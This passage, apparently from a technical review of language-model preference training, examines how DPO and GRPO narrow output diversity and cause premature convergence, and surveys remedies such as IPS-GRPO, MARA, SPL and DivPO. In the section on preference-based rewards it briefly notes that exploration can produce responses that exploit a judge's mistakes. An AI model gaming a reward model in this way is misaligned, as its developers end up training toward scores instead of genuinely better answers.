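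### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary only the share or weight of on-policy pairs and compare diversity at equal reward. Several studies vary the source of the pairs but judge the trained models on quality. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) found that gains from DPO in several languages depended on the model's own responses. *InCo-DPO* (2025) found that a Mistral model instead improved more on pairs from a much stronger model, probably because those responses earned higher rewards. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) combines on-policy and off-policy pairs and notes that off-policy responses from many models are more varied than one model's samples. Changing the source therefore tends to change both quality and variety.

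A clean experiment would start every run from the same model, with the same prompts and judge. The on-policy share of the pairs would be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Further runs on one fixed dataset would compare equal weights with WPO's weights and with weights based only on the loser. The prompts should have several equally good answers that a program or a careful reader can sort into modes. The main controls would be these:

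| Control | How to apply it | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| KL strength | Use the same β and a fixed reference model in each comparison, then repeat at several values of β | Differences in the target distribution |
| Reward | Compare saved models with equal reward on new prompts, as scored by a separate judge | One model having simply learned more |
| Number of updates | Match updates, batch size and learning rate, and scale the weights to average 1 in every batch | Longer training, or small weights acting as a lower learning rate |
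| Sampling temperature | Generate pairs at a temperature of 1 without top-p, and test all models at the same settings | Rare responses disappearing before training, or differences in decoding |
| Pair quality | Match the rewards and lengths of winners and losers | Better data from a stronger model |

Runs with the same number of updates often reach different rewards, so researchers would need to save each model at regular intervals and report diversity against both updates and reward.

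The off-policy pairs need their own control. For the teacher learning pupils' names, the model suggests a seating plan twelve times as often as flashcards. One off-policy dataset should keep that ratio in another model's wording, and another should contain both suggestions equally often. If the frequency of each mode causes the narrowing, the 12-to-1 dataset should narrow the model about as much as its own initial samples do. If familiar wording matters more, the model's own samples should narrow it more. Comparing a run that keeps using those initial samples with one that refreshes them would show how much the feedback loop adds.

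Estimating the share of a mode that makes up 5% of responses, with a standard error of one percentage point, takes about 475 responses per prompt, or fewer if results are averaged over prompts. Only acceptable answers should count, so that a drop in errors isn't mistaken for a loss of diversity. Each condition also needs several runs with different random seeds. If the mode that was most common at the start becomes dominant in nearly every run, training is favouring common responses. If different modes become dominant in different runs, drift is the better explanation, and larger groups of samples or a lower learning rate should reduce the loss of diversity.

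## Whether reduced diversity stops training from finding better responses

Preference training converges prematurely when better responses become too rare to sample, so the reward ends lower than it could have. A disappointing final reward can also have other causes. Training may have stopped too soon, or the KL penalty may have held the policy near the reference model, as intended. Convergence was premature only if the reward would have ended higher had the policy kept producing the alternatives it lost.

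### How many samples a rare response needs

If a policy gives a response with probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent samples is $1-(1-p)^n$. For small $p$, it takes about $3/p$ samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the response.

| Probability of the response | Samples for a 50% chance | Samples for a 95% chance | Groups of 64 for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
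| 1 in 20 | 14 | 59 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 47 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 469 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 693,147 | 3 million | 46,800 |

These are samples for a single prompt, and many training runs visit each prompt only a few times. Online DPO with two responses per visit would need 150 visits to have a 95% chance of sampling a response with a 1 in 100 probability.

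The figures in the table also depend on $p$ staying constant. If it did, any response would appear eventually. But suppose a response starts at 1 in 100 and its probability halves after every group of 64 because competing responses are becoming more likely. The expected number of appearances is then only 1.28, however long training lasts, and there is a 28% chance that the response never appears.

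Once a better response appears, it still has to overtake the common one. If the two responses' rewards differ by 0.2, the plain gradient in the small model with one logit per response raises the log-ratio in favour of the better response at a rate of $0.4\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the better response's probability. Growing from 1% to 50% takes about 270 units of time, and growing from 0.1% to 50% takes about 2,500, so a response that starts ten times rarer needs roughly ten times as long. Under the replicator equation, the same increases take 23 and 35 units.

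*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) analyses a similar case with three actions, where the best action is rare and a good one is common. Training first reinforces the good action, and the best one can become more likely only later. Someone looking at the policy during the first stage can't tell whether the best action will become more likely much later or never. With a limited training budget, the difference may not matter much.

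### When a model's own responses are a poor place to start

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the most relevant experiment on preference training in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, presented at ICLR in 2026. They gave three models two rounds of DPO and tried all four orderings of on-policy and off-policy data. The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of other models' responses, and the on-policy pairs came from the model as it stood at the start of each round. The same automatic judge, PairRM, labelled both kinds, so the two datasets reflect the same preferences.

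The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length.

| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| One round, off-policy | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| One round, on-policy | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
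| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

In the first round, on-policy data (the model's own responses) raised Llama-3's win rate by 9.5 points, while off-policy data raised it by 3.1. Zephyr gained more from off-policy data, 12.7 points compared with 5.6 from on-policy data. Off-policy data always raised Phi-2's win rate more, but by small margins. With 805 test instructions, a win rate near 5% has a standard error of up to about 0.8 points, so some of Phi-2's differences may be due to chance.

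Zephyr's results look most like premature convergence, but a slow start explains them at least as well. Two on-policy rounds left the model at 19.2%, while starting with off-policy data and then switching took it to 33.3%. The on-policy start seems to have done little lasting damage, though, because following it with a round of off-policy data brought Zephyr to 22.2%, slightly above the 20.8% that the same kind of data achieved from scratch. Two rounds are also too few to show where on-policy training would have ended.

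Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages. In the first, preference injection, the model rarely produces responses the judge rates highly, so it learns little from its own samples about what a good response looks like and more from varied responses from elsewhere. In the second, preference fine-tuning, the model already produces good responses and benefits more from high-quality data close to its current behaviour. On this account, Llama-3 was in the second stage from the start, Zephyr reached it after one off-policy round, and Phi-2 never did.

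To separate the effect of variety from that of the data's source, they built a third dataset by sampling responses from Llama-3 and used it to train Zephyr. These responses were off-policy for Zephyr, and better but less varied than those in UltraFeedback. Training on them in the first round raised Zephyr's win rate to only 13.5%, almost the same as training on its own responses. After an off-policy round, however, training on the Llama-3 responses raised the win rate from 20.8% to 29.3%, while more UltraFeedback data raised it only to 23.8%. UltraFeedback was evidently useful at the start for some reason other than being off-policy. Variety is a plausible reason, although the two datasets also differ in style and in how far their responses are from Zephyr's.

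Developers can estimate which stage a model is in before training it. For each prompt, the judge compares two of the model's responses with two off-policy ones, and the model counts as in the second stage if its responses win more than half the comparisons. Before any training, Llama-3's responses won 62%, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. After its off-policy round, Zephyr's won 66%. The result also depends on the judge and the off-policy data, so the same model could be in different stages with different datasets.

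This test measures the quality of responses, not their variety, and it failed once in the main experiments. After an on-policy round, Zephyr's responses won 58% of the comparisons, but off-policy data still helped it more. Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to the on-policy responses' lower quality after adjusting for length. Quality may therefore explain more of the overall pattern than the two-stage account suggests.

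Two more small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, also did better with off-policy data in every comparison. Results were broadly similar with another training loss, SLiC-HF, except that Llama-3's win rate fell to 12.7% when it trained on off-policy data first and on-policy data second. Sun and colleagues call the two stages a simplification and suggest that blending the data gradually might work better than switching suddenly.

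### What the proof about coverage guarantees

A proof presented at ICML in 2026 seems to point the other way. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, show that on-policy sampling can make each round of data more informative than the last. Coverage here means how well samples from the policy reveal the differences between responses that matter under the target distribution. Formally, let $V(\pi)$ be the covariance matrix of the responses' features when $\pi$ produces them. The coverage constant is the smallest $C$ for which

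$$V(\pi^*)\preceq C\,V(\pi),$$

meaning that in no direction do the features vary more than $C$ times as much under the target as under the policy. A small $C$ is good. It can't exceed the largest ratio between a response's probability under the target and its probability under the policy, so a response with 50% of the target but only 1% of the policy could push it as high as 50.

The argument is that a large enough first batch brings the policy somewhat closer to the target, which improves its coverage. A second batch of the same size then gives a more accurate estimate and brings the policy closer still. The error shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size.

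A learner limited to samples from the initial policy keeps its original coverage throughout training. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$ in the policy's parameters, it needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ samples in the worst case, where $C$ is now the worst coverage at the initial distance $R$ from the target. On-policy DPO needs about $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ or $R^2/\varepsilon^2$, whichever is larger. With $C=10{,}000$, $R=9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, on-policy DPO needs about 45,000 samples and the limited learner needs about a million, ignoring constant factors.

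The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the judge's labels reflect the true preferences. With a biased judge, the policy converges on the judge's preferences.
- The policy is a linear softmax model. Each response has fixed features, and training adjusts only their weights.
- Some setting of those weights reproduces the target exactly, and the target varies in every feature direction.
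- Each round minimises the DPO loss fully, with the original reference model as the anchor.
- Every batch is larger than a threshold proportional to $C$.

The theorem's last assumption excludes the case in which premature convergence is most likely, where the best response is so rare that a batch probably won't contain it. Kim and colleagues point out that offline learning needs the same minimum number of samples, and that no learner starting from the initial policy can avoid this requirement in the worst case. In the worst case, that minimum also grows exponentially with $R$. A low β makes a very large minimum more likely, since it moves the target further from the reference model.

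Reduced diversity is also less of an obstacle in the linear model than in one with a separate logit for every response. Because responses share features, a policy can learn that a response is good from similar responses. Language models also generalise in this way, but their features change during training, and what they generalise may be harmful.

A policy can improve its coverage of the target while losing nearly all its diversity, as happens when it approaches a target that puts 98% of its probability on one response. The proof therefore counts against the second concern about on-policy emphasis, that it stops training too early, but doesn't address the first, that it reduces diversity.

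It also suggests why some outside data might help. Kim and colleagues analyse a sampler that draws half of each batch from the policy and half from a fixed distribution, chosen in advance to vary in every feature direction. Training with this sampler converges in two rounds, however poor the policy's initial coverage. Calculating such a distribution over all possible texts isn't feasible, but Zephyr's success with varied off-policy data followed by its own samples fits the same reasoning.

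### Problems that a model stops being able to solve

Reasoning tasks allow a more direct test because a program can detect a rare correct answer. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The trained models were more accurate on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

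The same reversal developed during training. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. If the base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, training could, in principle, have made it solve that problem routinely. If the trained model never solves it, its reward on that problem is lower than training could have achieved, even though the average reward rose.

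Lucky guesses explain little of the base model's lead at large $k$. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable grade-school problems, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems. The trained model's lower entropy doesn't fully explain the lead either. When they raised its temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, it improved slightly but still trailed at large $k$. Sampling 32 responses per problem during training instead of 8 also helped slightly. Adding a weak KL penalty, with a β of 0.001, left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse, which is surprising if the penalty is supposed to preserve the base model's abilities.

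*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* compares reinforcement learning with repeated sampling from the unchanged base model. It counts how many training problems each model has solved at least once after the same number of attempts per problem. For example, 10 epochs of training with 16 responses per problem are compared with 160 responses per problem from the base model. The model being trained had solved more problems at first, but it later fell behind the base model.

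If each problem had its own parameters, this couldn't happen. Groups in which every answer is wrong produce no update apart from the KL term, so the policy would stay the same on a problem until it first solved it. The loss of diversity must therefore spread from other problems. The counts support this, because the policy produced fewer different answers during training than the base model did, even on problems that neither had yet solved.

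The same work then tested a remedy, a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ for an answer that training had already produced $N$ times for that problem. Training then solved more problems. This is the best evidence that a lack of exploration was holding training back, because encouraging rare answers should not have helped if ordinary training had already found everything within reach. Accuracy on new problems did not improve consistently until the researchers subtracted a constant from the bonus, so that common answers received a penalty. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus until its fourth appearance. A separate version, which penalised repeated answers within a batch, increased variety at test time more.

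Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, investigated what causes the spread. To a first approximation, an update on one response changes the log-probability of another by the product of the learning rate, the first response's advantage, and the dot product of the two responses' gradients. They tracked this influence on correct solutions that the base model had written. As training went on, updates increasingly lowered the probability of those solutions, and pass@256 dropped below the base model's after about 300 steps. Larger declines in the solutions' probability were associated with larger declines in pass@k.

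They blame on-policy sampling, because most successes come from problems that the model already solves often, and few or none come from hard problems. When they trained mainly on problems with a low success rate, and added a forward KL term to preserve earlier behaviour, pass@k improved during training. Because those samples were still on-policy, the results suggest that the uneven distribution of successes across problems is more to blame than the use of the model's own responses in itself. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly finds that the losses are concentrated on problems whose correct answers are too rare to appear reliably in the sampled groups.

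### Whether longer training finds new solutions

One reply is that these runs were too short. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU hours on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction following. As the policy moves away from the reference model, the KL penalty can dominate the updates and stop progress. When that happened, or when validation scores fell, the team replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, which reset the penalty to zero, and restarted the optimizer. Over eight successive runs, average single-attempt scores rose by 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles, though part of the puzzle gain came from learning the required answer format.

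One of their comparisons illustrates premature convergence within a single training run. The reward started higher with a sampling temperature of 0.6 than with 1.2, but at 1.2 it kept improving and eventually overtook the reward at 0.6. Accuracy on competition mathematics did the same. They suggest that the less varied samples led the policy to exploit mediocre patterns. The higher temperature also worked better late in training, although they warn that this result may depend on the model.

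Higher single-attempt scores can't show whether a model solves new problems. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested the models from this line of work with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each problem. The longer-trained version solved 48 problems that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve. A few problems will be solved by only one of the two models through luck, but luck alone would make gains and losses about equal.

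The detailed results support both sides of the dispute. On one hard graph-colouring task, the trained model solved 96% of problems in one attempt and the base model 12%, but both solved all of them with 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, the trained model still led at the largest number of attempts tested, so it probably learned something new there. On a task about counting legs, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model scored 30% and the base model 40%. The losses were much smaller in larger models. After training, one 14-billion-parameter model solved 8 new problems out of almost 3,000 but failed on 23 it had solved before.

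In a run that Wu and colleagues tracked themselves, more training did not reverse the trend. On a set of olympiad problems, the model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 by step 30, and had gained 5 and lost 61 by step 300. This run used a different recipe without the resets, so it doesn't show what the resets achieve. Wu and colleagues also found that the NVIDIA model's token entropy had risen while its final answers had become more concentrated, so keeping token entropy high doesn't guarantee continued exploration.

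Training on other models' solutions often widens the range of problems a model can solve. In Yue and colleagues' tests, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions beat the base model at every number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combines outside help with reinforcement learning. Its method identifies problems at or beyond the edge of the model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Pass@1 and pass@256 both rose in three model families. These results suggest that reinforcement learning can build on such solutions once another source has supplied them.

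Tasks with several steps may differ from mathematics. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to answer questions by searching a small set of documents. Some questions needed two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question, the base model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the trained model solved 81. The trained model solved five that the base model had missed and missed one that the base model had solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time, so this is weak evidence of new ability. After supervised fine-tuning on expert examples for the same 200 training problems, the model solved only 73, so imitation does not always widen coverage. On mathematics, which was not part of the training,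 reinforcement learning made no net difference.

Most of these models have between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and in Wu and colleagues' tests the losses were smaller in larger models. The results show that premature convergence can happen, but they are a poor guide to how much it harms the largest current models.

### From checkable answers to preferred behaviour

The sampling arithmetic applies to any kind of response, including useful clarifying questions that the model rarely asks. Spillover between prompts should apply too, so a model that learns to answer factual questions immediately might also stop asking clarifying questions when someone wants advice about a difficult decision.

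Better responses are harder to recognise when training relies on preferences than when a program can check the answer. A program accepts a correct proof however unusual it is, so one success is enough to start reinforcing it. A judge may reject an unfamiliar response that would have served the user better, particularly if the benefit appears only later in the conversation. More exploration would not help in that case, because training would make the better response less likely each time it appeared. Exploration can also do harm by producing responses that exploit the judge's mistakes. *Scaling Up RL* gives the vulnerability of learned reward models to such exploitation as a reason for using checkable rewards.

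Resetting the reference model is also riskier with a learned reward, because each reset adds rounds of selection. When all correct answers earn the same reward, the extra rounds remove only errors. But a reward model gives almost every response a slightly different score, and each reset compounds the effect of those differences. For this reason, Kim and colleagues advise against using the latest policy as the anchor in on-policy DPO. A technique that helped a mathematics model keep improving could make a chat model settle on one style of answer.

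The exploration bonus requires counting distinct answers. This is feasible in mathematics because the base models gave fewer than 50 different answers to a problem on average. With advice, someone would first have to decide which responses count as the same suggestion.

Preference training may be less likely to stall completely than training on mathematics problems with a right-or-wrong reward. That reward gives no credit for a nearly correct method, so a policy that never succeeds learns nothing. In preference training, a judge can reward each small improvement. For example, if a teacher wants to learn thirty names and the model suggests a seating plan, training can gradually make that suggestion clearer or more specific. However, these improvements may never lead the model to suggest flashcards, even if flashcards would work better. Training is most likely to miss better responses when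 they differ in kind from what the model usually produces.

Pass@k has no exact counterpart for preferences. However, researchers could use a judge not used in training to compare the best of 256 responses from an early version of the model with the best of 256 from the final version. On prompts where the early version's best response wins, they could add that response to the training data and continue training the final model. If its average reward then rose and stayed higher than in a control run with the same number of extra updates, the original training had probably converged too early.

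## Training methods that keep several kinds of response

The easiest way to get more varied responses is to raise the sampling temperature, which needs no further training, but this does little to restore kinds of response that training has almost removed. Suppose a single token determines whether the model suggests a walk or baking bread, and the token for bread has a probability of one in a million. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.4 increases that probability to only about one in 19,000.

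The same temperature can ruin the rest of the text. Suppose that 10,000 unsuitable tokens share 0.1% of the probability equally at every position. At a temperature of 1, a 200-token response has an 82% chance of containing none of them. At 1.4, their combined share rises to about 9%, so a response of that length contains about 18 of them on average. When Slocum and colleagues used a DPO model to write short stories about doctors, a temperature of 1.4 made the doctors' names more varied but also produced many non-words. Lanchantin and colleagues found that changing the temperature didn't solve the lack of variety in invented personas, because quality fell sharply. Top-p sampling removes many unsuitable tokens, but it can also remove rare good ones.

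To keep several kinds of response, researchers have scaled the reward, flattened the target distribution, chosen different preference pairs or trained several models at once. Most of these methods resemble a niching technique from evolutionary computation.

### Dividing rewards by frequency

IPS-GRPO, the method that Sinha and colleagues propose, changes how GRPO uses its rewards. IPS stands for inverse probability scaling. For each group of sampled responses, the algorithm does the following:

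1. It extracts an outcome from each response, such as a final answer or a molecule.
2. It calculates the fraction of the group that reached each outcome.
3. It divides each reward by that fraction, or by a fixed floor if the fraction is smaller.
4. It runs the usual GRPO update on the scaled rewards.

Dividing by the fraction differs from dividing by the number of copies only by a constant factor, which GRPO's normalization removes. Without the floor, step 3 is therefore fitness sharing with a radius so small that only identical outcomes count as similar.

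Suppose that in a group of 20 responses to the teacher who wants to learn pupils' names, 12 suggest a seating plan, 1 suggests flashcards and 7 suggest waiting. The table shows the total normalized score of all the responses that make each suggestion, with no floor.

| Suggestion | Copies | Reward | Total under GRPO | Total under IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seating plan | 12 | 1 | +8.8 | −1.0 |
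| Flashcards | 1 | 1 | +0.7 | +4.3 |
| Waiting | 7 | 0 | −9.5 | −3.3 |

GRPO mostly reinforces the seating plan. IPS-GRPO reinforces the flashcards and slightly discourages the seating plan, which already has more than its share. It also discourages waiting only about a third as strongly as GRPO does, because the single large reward for flashcards increases the standard deviation that GRPO divides by.

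In the small model with one logit per outcome, the scaled rewards change each logit at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=r_i-p_i\sum_k r_k.$$

This is zero when $p_i=r_i/\sum_k r_k$, so the probabilities settle in proportion to the rewards, which is also the balance that fitness sharing reaches. The result requires non-negative rewards and assumes the algorithm can use each outcome's true probability. In practice, scaling cannot help a rare outcome in the many groups where it doesn't appear.

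Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which a model proposes hypotheses that fit some observations. Each problem has a finite set of valid answers, so they could measure the share of those answers that each trained model found. FlowRL, one of the methods they compared, also aims to make outcomes proportional to reward.

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
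| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These are large gains, though the 43.9% for causal graphs is the best of 15 combinations of group size and floor. The other combinations gave between 17.6% and 42.2%, all above GRPO. Sinha and colleagues recommend moderate group sizes and a low floor, but the results show no clear pattern. With a floor of 0.2, the model found 43.9% of answers with groups of 16, 25.6% with groups of 32 and 42.2% with groups of 64.

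IPS-GRPO also helped in a search for drug molecules, where it replaced the learning rule in REINVENT, an established system. With 10,000 evaluations, it found 1,580 different molecules that scored above 0.85, compared with 418 for REINVENT. On a second task, with 5,000 evaluations and a threshold of 0.80, it found 1,478 and REINVENT found one. Preserving several outcomes seems to have made the search more successful as well as more varied, as the theory of premature convergence would predict.

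IPS-GRPO preserves diversity only among what it counts as different outcomes. On the grid with 35 paths to one endpoint and 7 to the other, the trained policy reached both endpoints about equally often but still converged on a few of the paths to each.

### Flattening the target distribution

IPS-GRPO depends on counting outcomes within a group. Three other methods use the probabilities that a language model already assigns to its responses.

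**Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA)**, from *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, raises the rewards of good responses that the reference model finds unlikely. It takes as an anchor a good response $y_a$ that the reference model finds likely. For another good response $y$ to have the same probability under the target distribution, its reward must be

$$\tilde r(y)=r(y_a)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

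If the reference model suggests a seating plan 12 times as often as flashcards, and β is 0.1, the flashcards need an extra reward of about 0.25 to offset this. With this adjustment and the KL penalty included, the effective reward of every good response is a constant minus $\beta\log\pi(y)$. A good response therefore loses reward as it becomes more common, as in fitness sharing, but the loss is much smaller. Doubling its probability lowers its effective reward by 0.07 at β = 0.1, whereas fitness sharing would halve its reward.

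The project reports more diversity without a loss of quality in language models and in a model that generates molecules. MARA's correction shrinks as β does, which is likely a weakness. At β = 0.001, the flashcards get only 0.0025 extra reward, so chance differences between samples could outweigh the correction for a long time.

**Differential smoothing**, from Gai and colleagues, treats correct and incorrect responses differently. It changes GRPO's normalized score $A$ as follows:

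$$A'(y)=\begin{cases}A(y)-\gamma_p\log\pi(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is correct,}\\ A(y)+\gamma_n\log\pi(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is incorrect.}\end{cases}$$

Because logarithms of probabilities are negative, unlikely correct responses get a bonus and unlikely incorrect ones get an extra penalty. This spreads probability among correct responses without encouraging unusual errors. It resembles fitness sharing applied only to candidates above a quality threshold.

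**Soft preference learning (SPL)**, from Slocum and colleagues, gives separate weights to the two parts of the KL penalty, the policy's entropy $H(\pi)$ and its cross-entropy with the reference model, $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The cross-entropy is the average of $-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over the policy's responses. The objective and its target are:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]+\alpha H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}.$$

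Setting $\alpha=\beta$ gives the usual objective. A larger $\alpha$ flattens the output distribution without increasing the weight on the reference model. Slocum and colleagues also derive a version of the DPO loss for this objective, so the method doesn't need a separate reward model.

The table shows the targets for the teacher's question at β = 0.1, with a reward of 1 for each of the two good suggestions and 0 for waiting. The differential smoothing targets are based on the theoretical version of the method, which adjusts the raw reward according to the starting model's probabilities.

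| Training objective | Seating plan | Flashcards | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 60% | 5% | 35% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 92% | 8% | 0.002% |
| Differential smoothing, $\gamma_p=0.03$, $\gamma_n=0.01$ | 85% | 15% | 0.002% |
| SPL, $\alpha=0.2$ | 77% | 22% | 0.4% |
| SPL, $\alpha=1$ | 47% | 37% | 16% |
| MARA | 50% | 50% | 0.001% |

SPL's entropy term treats good and bad responses alike, so waiting reappears as $\alpha$ grows. MARA and differential smoothing avoid this by first identifying which responses are good. In theory, differential smoothing gives the same equal split as MARA when $\gamma_p=\beta$.

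### How the flatter targets performed

Gai and colleagues tested differential smoothing on mathematics problems and on Countdown, a puzzle in which a model combines three or four numbers to reach a target. On Countdown, it raised pass@k by about 4% at every $k$. On five mathematics tests, it raised pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 points and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points compared with ordinary GRPO.

They also compared both methods with the untrained base model. With one attempt, GRPO beat the base model by 9.5 points and differential smoothing beat it by 12.7. With 8,192 attempts, GRPO was 3.8 points behind the base model, while differential smoothing was 1.6 points ahead. GRPO did slightly better than differential smoothing between 16 and 128 attempts, so differential smoothing helped most on problems that the models rarely solved. This suggests that a model can improve at its first attempt without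 losing its rarer solutions.

Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with SPL and compared it with DPO at different temperatures, using three measures of quality and three of diversity. SPL gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity for all nine pairs of measures. For six pairs, it also beat DPO with top-p and two other sampling methods that limit the choice of tokens. On hard grade-school mathematics problems with 128 attempts, SPL beat plain DPO by 10% and DPO with a higher temperature by 4%. Plain DPO was best on the easy and medium problems, where greater variety mainly led to more mistakes.

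Slocum and colleagues argue that SPL has an advantage over temperature because it flattens the probabilities of whole responses. This keeps the responses in the same order of likelihood, which changing the temperature token by token may not do. But keeping the order doesn't guarantee mostly sensible text, because there are vastly more nonsensical responses than sensible ones. If the token probabilities at each position didn't depend on the earlier text, both kinds of flattening would give the same distribution. SPL's stability in these tests may therefore owe as much to what the network learned from limited training as to the target distribution.

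SPL was less reliable in a later comparison. Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, found that it increased diversity for most of the models they tested. But with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it gave the least diverse responses of any method, and with two Llama models the quality of responses fell below that of the untrained model. The researchers propose maximizing entropy subject to a minimum average reward. Their simplest version drops the reference model, so its target gives equal probability to all responses with equal rewards. This saves memory but removes a safeguard, because nonsense that the reward model scores as highly as a good response is just as likely under this target.

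### Choosing rare winners for preference pairs

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), from Lanchantin and colleagues, keeps the DPO loss and changes only which responses form a pair:

1. Sample a pool of responses to a prompt and score them with a reward model.
2. Put responses close to the highest reward in one set and responses close to the lowest in another. A threshold $\rho$ defines "close" as a percentage of the range between the two rewards.
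3. Take the most unusual response in the high-scoring set as the winner.
4. Take the least unusual response in the low-scoring set as the loser.

Suppose the rewards run from 0.1 to 0.9 and $\rho$ is 25%. Responses above 0.7 can be the winner in a preference pair, and those below 0.3 can be the loser. The pool contains several seating plans scoring up to 0.9, one suggestion of flashcards at 0.75 and several suggestions of waiting. Ordinary best-against-worst pairing picks a seating plan as the winner, while DivPO picks the flashcards. At $\rho=0$ the two methods are the same.

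Lanchantin and colleagues' method resembles novelty search restricted to good candidates. They tried three measures of how unusual a response is: its probability under the model, how often its words appear in the pool of candidates, and an assessment by another language model.

Their persona task gives the most striking results. The table compares the average share of distinct names, cities and occupations under DPO and DivPO.

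| Pairing method | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 20.4% | 8.5% |
| DivPO, word frequency | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| DivPO, model probability | 45.7% | 46.3% |

Diversity collapsed when a model was trained on its own fresh samples with DPO, but not with DivPO. Under DivPO, a name starts to lose comparisons once it becomes common, so the model's latest samples help correct the imbalance. This is good evidence that on-policy sampling need not narrow a model's output, and that the rule for choosing winners can matter more than where the responses come from.

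However, the persona test was unusually favourable to the method. All valid personas earned the same reward, so the rule could choose rare winners without lowering the reward. The word-frequency version also counted names, cities and occupations during training, the same attributes that the evaluation counted.

For the task of listing five words for a story, Lanchantin and colleagues used a learned reward instead. With $\rho=30\%$, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, but their average reward was 6.4% lower. The researchers sampled and scored 100 responses for each training prompt, which took much more computation than making an ordinary preference pair.

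They then gave each list of words to the original Llama model, which wrote a full story from it. The gain was smaller for the stories. At $\rho=30\%$, they contained about 15% more distinct words than stories based on DPO's lists, and their rewards were slightly lower.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, apply a related method to agents, which act in several steps. They use a larger model to propose alternative actions at intermediate points in a successful attempt. They run each alternative to the end, then train a small model to keep several of the successful ones. If the reference model is 12 times as likely to produce one success as another, their usual setting aims to reduce that ratio to about 3.5. On three benchmarks, including an online shopping task, the method produced more successes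 and a greater variety of successful strategies than the other training methods. The larger model can also supply kinds of response that the small model would rarely sample, which reweighting the small model's own responses cannot do.

### Evolving a population of models

All these methods store every mode in one set of parameters. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *EvoPref*, instead evolve a population of 32 adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes the behaviour of a fixed base model, here Mistral-7B-Instruct. Each of 50 generations has four steps:

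1. Score every adapter for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty.
2. Place it in an archive, a 10 × 10 × 10 grid of the three scores, if its cell is empty or it is better than the adapter already there.
3. Choose parents with NSGA-II, an algorithm that favours the best available trade-offs between objectives and, among those, adapters with few close neighbours.
4. Add random noise to their weights and sometimes blend them with an adapter from the archive.

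The archive works like MAP-Elites, except that its cells represent scores instead of kinds of behaviour, so two adapters that give different advice but earn similar scores compete for the same cell. The ban on duplicate fitness values fails on TwoMax for a similar reason.

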